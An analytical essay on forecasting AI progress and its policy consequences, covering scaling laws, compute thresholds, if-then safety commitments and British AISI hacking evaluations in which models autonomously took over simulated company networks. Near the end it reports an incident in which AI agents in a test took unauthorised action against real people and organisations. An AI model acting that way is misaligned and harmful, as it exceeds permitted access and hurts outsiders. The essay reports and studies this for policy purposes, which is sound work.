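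A sensible forecast was bound to miss, and nobody could know in advance in which direction. If hundreds of forecasters reason the same way, they will all miss in the same direction at the same time. Their errors will look like bias, but correcting for them will help only until the trend changes again.

Even with hindsight, the new trend is hard to identify. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on each of four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the following months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. Across those three, a pair of straight lines performed best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started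 higher and improved two to three times as fast.

But several other curves fit nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a growth rate. They also tried a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a particular date. Curves that look almost the same on past data can imply very different futures. The fourth measure, a set of programming problems that allows models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

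Past errors also don't always show forecasters which way to adjust. The predictions in Katja Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers were too early as often as they were too late, so they gave no reason to expect that her 2022 survey would be too late on every milestone that was reached. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark. If she had therefore expected slower progress in 2026, her forecast for time horizons, which was already far too low, would have been even further off.

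Forecasters have also given ranges that were too narrow. Two of the four results in Steinhardt's 2022 contest fell outside the 90% ranges. If the ranges had been right and the results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about one in twenty. Bias explains part of this, because a range centred in the wrong place misses more often. But people who might be biased should widen their ranges to allow for that.

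### One wrong number

Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, the most influential AI forecast of its time, predicted human-level general AI in the 2050s. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of a human brain, and then worked out when companies could afford it. Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) and now thinks its date is about twenty years too late.

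Most of Cotra's inputs held up well, including her estimates of how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. This error and some smaller ones in the same direction led her to expect the effective computing power available for training to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

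Alexander finds this encouraging, because replacing one or two numbers nearly repairs the forecast. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into a later version of the model, its date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The bias seems easier to fix now than it was in 2020, when Cotra had little else to go on. Her figure for how fast algorithms improve came mainly from one paper about image recognition, and later research found that they improve much faster on harder tasks. She wrote that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main one. Her model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate, partly because it treated uncertain growth rates as single fixed numbers.

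*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, blames the method. Multiplying rough guesses works well when the errors are independent. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five, but if all the errors go the same way, it is wrong by a factor of 32. The reply also points out that much of the recent speed-up in AI progress came from letting models compute for longer before answering, something Cotra's model left out.

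Alexander considers a doubling in the rate of progress too small to matter when progress has to cover twelve orders of magnitude. He is probably right about forecasts that look decades ahead. But for a forecast one or two years ahead, the doubling is most of what anyone would want to know.

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation for the late date, that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. On this view, if the figure for algorithms had been higher, other inputs would have been changed to keep the conclusion respectable. Cotra's later revisions moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she attributed them mostly to further thought rather than events. Alexander doubts the theory because Cotra had so few studies to choose from. But if social pressure does influence forecasters in general, better data will not remove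 the bias.

### How many surprises were there?

Ten wrong forecasts are not ten pieces of evidence if one event caused them all. When every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the amount of independent information in n errors is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten errors with a correlation of 0.8 count as only about 1.2 independent errors. Scores on different AI benchmarks are probably closely correlated. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability number, which explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

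Measurements of AI progress often come from the same source. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected 71 measurements of AI progress and its effects, 52 of them from METR's time-horizon work. The collection was as concentrated as if it had drawn equally on about 1.85 sources. If METR's tasks suited a new kind of model unusually well, all 52 measurements could be misleading at once. Costa chose the measurements for a particular analysis, so METR's share may differ in the wider literature.

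One could group most of the misses since 2022 into perhaps three events. Larger models improved more than people expected, then reasoning models arrived, and in 2026 AI began to speed up AI research noticeably. All three made progress faster. But three coin tosses all come up heads one time in eight, so this is only modest evidence that forecasters have a lasting bias toward predicting slow progress, and equally thin evidence that AI progress is erratic.

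People also hear more about the misses where AI progressed faster than expected. Suppose forecasters make 100 well-calibrated forecasts with 80% ranges. About ten results will be faster than the range and about ten slower. News outlets report that an AI has won a mathematics medal, but usually not that AI still can't organise a children's party. If nine of the fast surprises and one of the slow ones become well known, readers will think the forecasters were strongly biased towards slow progress, even though they weren't.

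The remedy is to score every question on a list written in advance. The 2022 tournament did this, and its participants still underestimated AI progress. But they overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Before the results came in, it would have been hard to tell which subjects' forecasts needed correcting, and in which direction.

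### From training error to abilities

AI progress can be smooth and surprising at the same time. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its training error, or loss, is high when it gives the correct token a low probability. A common scaling law has the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other numbers from smaller models. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model became, because the next word isn't always predictable. The other two terms shrink smoothly as N and D grow.

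The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small improvement could come from slightly better grammar everywhere or much better chemistry in a few places, and the formula gives no way to tell which.

Scoring makes prediction harder. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single error makes the final answer wrong.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
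|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that such jumps may be a mirage created by all-or-nothing scoring. Under that scoring, a model can improve steadily while its score hardly moves for a long time. When researchers instead measure the probability that a model gives to the right answer, the curve is often smooth.

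If so, a researcher who tracked that probability in small models could predict the jump, but only if somebody had thought of the task and built a test for it. The jump is also real in terms of harm, because a cyberattack that gets nine of its ten steps right may do no damage.

Some jumps in ability remain under smoother scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold, whichever kind of score they used. A company can predict when a model's loss will reach a given level, but it may not know where the threshold is until a model has passed it.

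Luck also affects whether progress looks sudden. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models of different sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds, which determine things like a model's starting values. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. But researchers usually train only one model of each size, so depending on the seeds, they could see either steady improvement or a sudden jump.

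The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They erased part of its final layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With the right mixture, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others failed almost completely, while a model three times larger learned the format every time. The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat 80 times, so it isn't clear how much luck affects the most advanced models.

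### Can researchers predict scores from scale?

Recent attempts to predict task scores disagree. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Small differences in method also mattered. On a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's models improved smoothly, while another group's results fluctuated.

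Five months later, researchers at Apple reported much better predictions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained their own models and used the formula

−log(Q) = A/C^α

In the formula, Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and C is the amount of computation used in training. The formula was fitted to smaller models and then used to predict scores on twelve benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was two percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points.

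Differences in how the models were trained help reconcile the two results. Krajewski and colleagues kept their training recipe fixed, while Lourie and colleagues used other groups' models, which were trained on different collections of text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks ability closely as long as the training data stays the same. A company that controls its own data can probably forecast its next model much better than outsiders can.

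The Apple method also can't warn anyone about an ability that every smaller model lacks, which matters a great deal for safety. When the researchers fitted the formula, they left out models that scored less than five percentage points above chance because those results were too noisy. The method therefore predicts only how an ability will grow once it has appeared. A factor of 6.7 is not very far ahead, since companies increase their training computation by that much in about 18 months at the recent growth rate of 3.6 times a year. The largest model in the test used less than half as much computation as GPT-3 did in 2020.

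Companies also keep training a model after the main run, for example on instructions or on problems with checkable answers. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high this further training can raise scores for each amount of computation. They used one period's models to set a ceiling that only the top 2% of models would exceed, then checked it against models from the next three months. The ceiling held almost exactly on four of six benchmarks.

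On difficult mathematics problems, the ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters kept rising, from 3% among the earliest models in the data to 94% among the latest. On a test of broad knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who knew how large future models would be could have guessed their knowledge scores reasonably well but been far off on mathematics. These figures come from freely downloadable models, and the most advanced models may behave differently.

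Reasoning models came partly from this kind of further training. A scaling law fitted to older models does not account for methods that have not been invented yet. Researchers can use it to see that new models perform better than their size would suggest, but only after those models have been built.

After a model's release, users can get more out of it, for example by letting it try a task many times. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts at programming problems raised success rates along a predictable curve, and that the gains were larger for models trained with more computation. A safety test that allows one attempt may therefore miss what a patient user could achieve with a way to check the answers.

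### What forecasters can foresee

Averages across many benchmarks are the easiest to forecast. Ho and colleagues combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale and found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), where 0.55 units is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Because the trend is steady, a forecast for the following year is fairly safe unless another method like reasoning comes along.

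Further ahead, a narrow range on the index becomes a wide range of time horizons. Ho and colleagues extended the trend by three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. An AI that can work alone for two and a half weeks would require very different plans from one that can work alone for seven months. Even this range assumes that the trend continues, and they warn that it may not.

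Forecasters can also do reasonably well on a familiar benchmark a year ahead, as the AI Digest survey showed. They do worse on specific dangerous abilities, such as helping beginners make biological or chemical weapons. The survey's respondents underestimated this ability, and Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts underestimated it by a wide margin. Abilities like this have few public scores to extrapolate from, and success may depend on getting every step right.

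Breakthroughs are even harder to forecast because they depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. No single correction seems to work for forecasts of social effects. The same respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so raising every forecast to correct for bias would have improved the revenue forecast but made the forecast of public concern worse.

To test the two explanations fairly, forecasters would record full probability ranges now for a long list of questions, alongside the output of a simple trend formula. After a year, someone could measure the average error and shift the remaining forecasts by that amount, without widening them. If bias is the main problem, the shifted 90% ranges should then contain about 90% of the results. If the misses continue on both sides, or another large shared miss follows the next new method, progress is hard to predict. The questions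 would have to include dangerous abilities and social effects, and the test would have to cover more than one change of method.

Outsiders would also need better measurements. Costa examined 62 AI systems and found only seven with both a public estimate of their training computation and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no computation estimate, including every one from 2026. Scaling laws can account for added computation but not for new methods, and without these estimates outsiders can't tell which of the two a surprising model used.

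Changes to the tests can also distort measured progress. When METR revised its time-horizon tasks, Costa compared seven models that had results on both versions. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so anyone who joined the two series would see an acceleration caused by the test. With only seven models, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 2.6. Costa estimates that detecting a distortion half that size would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

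## What do lawmakers, companies and safety researchers need to know in advance?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem in regulating new technology that scholars call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, homes and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

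The pacing problem is that engineers can change a technology within months, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. Lawmakers who knew exactly what was coming could still be too late, but they would know when to start. To be ready in time, they need more warning than their lead time, which is how long it takes to get a safeguard, law or institution working.

Lawmakers have less time to prepare when AI progress speeds up. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If officials are worried about attacks eight times as long as any that models can manage now, which is three doublings away, the first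 estimate gives them 24 months and the second about 14. A law that takes 18 months to prepare would be ready six months early under the first estimate but about four months late under the second.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks builds up slowly. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the law firm Wiggin, the experts consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They do not tell governments which of these possibilities to plan for.

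People who wait for evidence about an AI model may get it only after the developer has replaced that model. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks from AI. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

To judge whether a late or broken rule was a failure of foresight, we can ask what the people involved would have done if they had known how AI would develop. If they would have done the same thing, or had no power to do anything better, something else caused the problem.

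### What a law has to foresee

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by what people used them for, so software that ranked job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would face almost none. This works well for a system with one purpose. But a general-purpose model can rank job applicants, write spam and tutor a chemistry student, and its developer may not know which of these a customer plans to do.

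National governments had started adding provisions for general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they left most of the details for later. Negotiators then spent much of 2023 on separate rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the original proposal.

Surprise caused most of this trouble. If the Commission had known in 2021 how many people would soon be using a single chatbot, it would hardly have left such systems out. It did have some warning, because OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers ten months earlier. The EU was lucky that ChatGPT appeared while the law was still a draft, because a draft is much easier to amend than a law that companies have already spent money to obey.

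The redrafted Act contains another forecast. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer has extra duties to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶, as Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* notes.

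Officials like to set thresholds based on training compute because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. But a compute threshold works only if models trained with less compute lack dangerous abilities.

Some of the error in that forecast was predictable. Better algorithms have been making training roughly three times as efficient each year, according to the later checks of Cotra's *Biological Anchors*. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 10²⁴ in 2026. Lawmakers who knew this could have set a threshold that decreased on a fixed schedule.

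Reasoning models were harder to plan for. OpenAI released its first, o1, about six weeks after the Act entered into force in August 2024. Much of these models' advantage comes from extra inference, the computation a model does while answering. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences depend on whether developers use the extra inference mostly when customers run the model or mostly inside the training process.

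A model below a training-computation threshold can perform like a much larger one if customers spend more computation running it, so no fixed amount of training marks the point where danger begins. A threshold can still count the computation developers spend running a model during training, for example when it works through thousands of problems and learns from its successes. The EU's rules count computation from later stages of training, but not what customers use afterwards.

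AISI has measured how much this matters for hacking. For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its researchers ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks with different amounts of inference. The results followed a pattern that one can write as

performance = a + b × log(inference computation)

Each tenfold increase in computation added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A training threshold may give officials some idea of the model's starting level, but it gives them no control over how much computation an attacker will buy.

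A real model soon showed the gap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. The model under R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

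That is a third of the EU's threshold. Turning the model into R1 took more computation, but probably not enough to reach the limit.

The drafters allowed for error by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it as systemic risks on other grounds. So a new method weakened the rule but did not make it useless. Better forecasts of model size would not have helped much, because the drafters would have needed to foresee the new method.

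President Trump revoked the executive order containing the American threshold on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The revocation was not a response to surprising AI progress, and it came before anyone could find out how well the threshold would work for reasoning models.

Even experts who saw the change early found its effects hard to judge. In February 2025, Ord wrote that heavy inference use by customers would lower the importance of models that anyone can download. Someone who downloads or steals a model still has to pay to run it, so just having the model is less useful if dangerous work needs a lot of inference. By October, Ord had softened this to "somewhat lower" in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

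An older American law, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, aged much worse. Congress passed it when record companies feared that digital tape would let people make perfect copies of music. The Act required digital recorders to contain a circuit that let the owner copy an original disc but not copy the copy. Manufacturers also had to pay a royalty on every recorder and blank tape. In return, record companies could not sue people for copying music at home for their own use.

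The law applied to machines whose main purpose was recording audio, which left out ordinary computers. Few people bought the digital tape recorders that Congress had meant to regulate, and within a few years the MP3 format had made music files small enough to store on a hard drive and send over the internet. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, also fell outside the law because it copied its files from a computer. Napster, a service for swapping music files, opened the same year.

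Surprise explains most, but not all, of that failure. Computer makers had wanted to stay outside the law, and would have wanted it even more if they had known what was coming. With better foresight, the record companies would have fought harder over the exemption, but they might still have lost.

### Promises that depend on a test

Some AI companies have tried to avoid forecasting dates by making if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt a stated safeguard once a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a company might promise stronger protection against misuse and theft once a model can help someone create a biological weapon, whenever that happens.

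But it does have to know a good deal else. It must name the dangerous capability before any model has it, and it needs a test that shows when a model has crossed the line. It also needs to know how long the safeguard takes to build. Let L be that lead time in months, and let W be the number of months between the first clear warning and the arrival of the capability. If L is larger than W, the company has to stop and wait:

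pause = L − W

If the safeguard takes 12 months and the company expects 9 months of warning, it should plan for a pause of 3 months. If progress goes twice as fast, the warning shrinks to 4.5 months and the pause grows to 7.5. A company that keeps its promise to pause is therefore safe from a surprise of this kind, but it loses more time. Without the pause, it needs much better forecasts, because nothing else covers the months between the end of the warning and the safeguard being ready.

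People disagreed about how firm the promise to stop was. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier definition of if-then commitments, under which developers would delay a model "if needed" to get safeguards ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read this as applying only if competitors also delayed. But the piece containing that definition also warned that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone, leaving the burden on responsible developers.

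Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was the best-known commitment of this type. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, reports on risk.

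One of the three main reasons Anthropic gave was that its capability levels turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use such unclear evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

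Anthropic could not tell what its existing models could do, mostly because measurement was poor. A perfect forecast of when the models would pass the tests would not have reduced that uncertainty. Fast progress added to the problem by making the slow laboratory studies out of date.

The company also blamed politics, and here its failed forecast was about politicians rather than AI. It had hoped that by the time models became more dangerous, governments would see the danger and coordinate on safeguards. Instead, Anthropic wrote, they moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

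Anthropic's remaining reason was that one company cannot build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. This difficulty was not a surprise either, because Anthropic had recognised it when it wrote the first policy.

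Anthropic defined its nearer safety levels in detail but left the later ones mostly blank because it could not foresee which safeguards would suit models several generations ahead. The detailed part worked fairly well. Anthropic built filters to block dangerous chemical and biological content and activated the corresponding level of protection in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy.

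Competition probably mattered more than Anthropic's list suggests. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make promises alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company that earns money from new models also has an interest in finding reasons not to pause. Surprise contributed by making pauses potentially longer and so more expensive, but Anthropic eased its restrictions mainly because of competition, politics and weak tests.

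OpenAI removed one milestone, its persuasion rating, in April 2025 for a different reason. It had decided that its risk framework should cover only severe risks that met a list of criteria, and that ordinary usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, could deal with persuasion.

No unexpected advance forced this decision, and a better forecast of AI progress would not have prevented it. Researchers could still study persuasion, and in December 2025 AISI published large experiments on the persuasiveness of chatbots in *Science*. But anyone whose plans depended on OpenAI's persuasion rating could no longer use it. Outsiders who plan around a milestone that a company controls have to predict the company's decisions as well as its technology.

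OpenAI kept its cybersecurity rating, and this one did lead to action. A model is rated "Critical", the highest level, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it increased its testing of safeguards. When thresholds are vague, it is sensible for a company to act if it cannot rule out that a model has reached one, although it will sometimes add protection it didn't need.

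### The British hacking tests

AISI's hacking tests show how little warning a safety institution can get. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises, which test separate hacking skills. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A real attack requires many such skills in sequence. To test this, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from first exploration to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, and the next best model completed 16.

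AISI qualified this result by noting that the network was small and weakly defended, nobody was watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It warned that undefended networks would soon be so easy for the best models that tests on them could not tell those models apart, and said it would build harder ones.

AISI correctly predicted what would happen to its tests, but not how soon. By May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both gone well beyond the 8-month and 4.7-month trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a new, faster trend. The estimates also depended on a token limit, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives as 2.5 million per task. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast AI appears to be progressing.

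The harder network, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models solved the network the first time AISI used it.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Result published | April 2026 | December 2026 |
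| Defences | Weak | Hardened, with automated protection |
| Route in | AISI planted one | AISI planted none |
| People watching for intruders | None | None |
| Best result | 3 of 10 runs (Claude Mythos Preview) | 12 of 12 runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

GPT-6 Astra solved the network in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. If the runs are independent, a model with a true success rate below about 76% would be unlikely to succeed 11 times out of 11.

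Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started on a computer with network access but no login details. AISI told it to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department, and gave it no other guidance. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

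AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Zero Energy also lacked some protections that a real company might have. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers were missing updates from September 2026 onwards. The simulation had no internet access, cloud services or real users.

A misconfigured router also helped the models. It let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI therefore says the models effectively started with a foothold in the network. The next version will test breaking in separately from moving around inside. The error may explain some of the difference between April and December, and AISI can't say exactly how much harder the new network was.

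Even so, the institute was surprised. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had already revised its forecasts upwards several times that year, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test had taken five months to build, and after its first use it could no longer measure progress by the best models.

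The schedule left little time for anyone to respond. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Four days later, OpenAI published its safety report and rated the model "Critical". The wider public learned of AISI's results two weeks after that. OpenAI did limit the danger by releasing the model with tighter safeguards and offering a less restricted version only to approved security specialists.

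Defenders have time to prepare until someone gets a comparable model without those safeguards. AISI found that the best freely downloadable models have been 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI was already publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra in late September 2026. If the gap stays the same, downloadable models will reach GPT-6 Astra's level between late January and late April 2027. However, AISI warned that it cannot tell from the gap it measured whether downloadable models will match the large jumps that began in spring 2026.

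A few months is very little time for a large organisation with old computer systems. Inference at $168 a run would not deter many attackers.

### Research aimed at the wrong system

Safety researchers have to guess what future AI systems will be like. A safety method usually depends on how a system learns, what it can do, or whether people can follow its reasoning. A method can take years to develop, and by then the dangerous systems may already be in use or may work differently than researchers expected.

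In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Two years later, its own tests had ruled out that argument for the strongest models. Developers can still use the template for weaker models, but for the strongest they need to show that safeguards work. AISI published an example of that type of argument in May 2025.

Safety research can also focus on a kind of system that developers later stop pursuing. Before language models became dominant, many theorists studied idealised agents that pursue a goal written as a mathematical formula. Today's leading systems learn from huge amounts of human text, and nobody writes their goals as a formula. Researchers still disagree about how much of the older theory applies to these systems.

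Surprises can help safety researchers too. Few of them had planned for reasoning models, which often write out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering. People or other models can check this reasoning for signs of cheating. But someone who spends two years building a better monitor for it is assuming that developers will keep it readable. In May 2026 AISI published a study of how people's ability to oversee AI systems might get worse.

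The unexpected progress may happen in a different kind of system. Suppose a laboratory builds an AI tool for biology and, to prevent misuse, gives access only to approved scientists. The safeguard could fail without any change to the tool if a coding agent can build a copy from the published paper. In October 2026, AISI reported a test of whether leading agents can do this. Someone forecasting only progress in biological AI would have missed this threat.

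This uncertainty makes a project less likely to be useful. As a rough example, suppose a project has a 60% chance of finishing in time and an independent 50% chance of suiting the systems that companies build. It then has only a 30% chance of being useful. A method that worked on either kind of system, and was as likely to be finished in time, would be an equally good bet even if it did half as much good.

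Surprise does more harm in safety research than in most of the policy cases, because a researcher cannot amend a finished method as easily as the EU can change a threshold. But safety research also depends on money, and better forecasts would not have paid for more research. In February 2026 AISI's Alignment Project, one of several funders of research on making AI systems behave as people intend, announced its first 60 grants and a total budget of £27 million. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of more than $90 billion a year.

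### Rules that need no forecast

Much of governance does not depend on predicting AI progress. A court can order a company to pay for harm even if nobody predicted when it would happen. People can also report accidents and learn from them without a forecast. AISI did this in 2026, when it found that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, improved the security of its tests and published an investigation of why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted an attack.

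Ordinary security practice is an even better example. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but said attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Richard Horne, the centre's head, blamed flaws that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). These organisations could have protected themselves years ago without knowing anything about AI.

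Organisations had a forecast too. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years. In November the British centre was still asking organisations to do the basics, so a more precise date would probably not have changed their minds.

This objection applies better to ordinary attackers than to the strongest models. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, and the two Astra models still broke into it in every run they completed, although the router error helped. Good practice delays attackers, but someone still has to estimate for how long. Liability also depends on foresight. In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If experts agree that nobody can predict what a new model will do, the company has a ready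 defence, unless the law makes it responsible regardless of fault.

Poor foresight and weak political will are also hard to separate. Anthropic found that its doubts about whether its models had crossed a threshold weakened its case for others to act. Officials who would rather not regulate can point to disagreement about when a danger will arrive, while those who want to act have to explain to voters and companies why they should pay now for protection against something that may be ten years away.

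## Does low predictability itself make a catastrophe more likely?

Officials who wait for a predicted date before preparing are betting that safeguards will be ready before the danger arrives. Their chance of being right depends on both when they expect the danger and how wide their range of dates is. The worked examples here use simple numbers for illustration, not estimates of real risks.

Suppose a set of safeguards will be ready in exactly six years. Dangerous AI will arrive at an uncertain date, and the possible dates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean is the middle date, and its standard deviation measures its width: about two thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The safeguards are late if the danger arrives before year 6, so

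chance of being late = Φ((6 − mean) / standard deviation)

Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a given point. If the mean is year 10 and the standard deviation is 2 years, year 6 is two standard deviations before the mean, so 2.3% of the curve lies below it.

| Mean arrival (illustration) | Standard deviation | Chance that safeguards are late | Average time without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
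| Year 10 | 2 years | 2.3% | Under 0.1 years |
| Year 10 | 4 years | 15.9% | 0.3 years |
| Year 4 | 2 years | 84.1% | 2.1 years |
| Year 4 | 4 years | 69.1% | 2.5 years |

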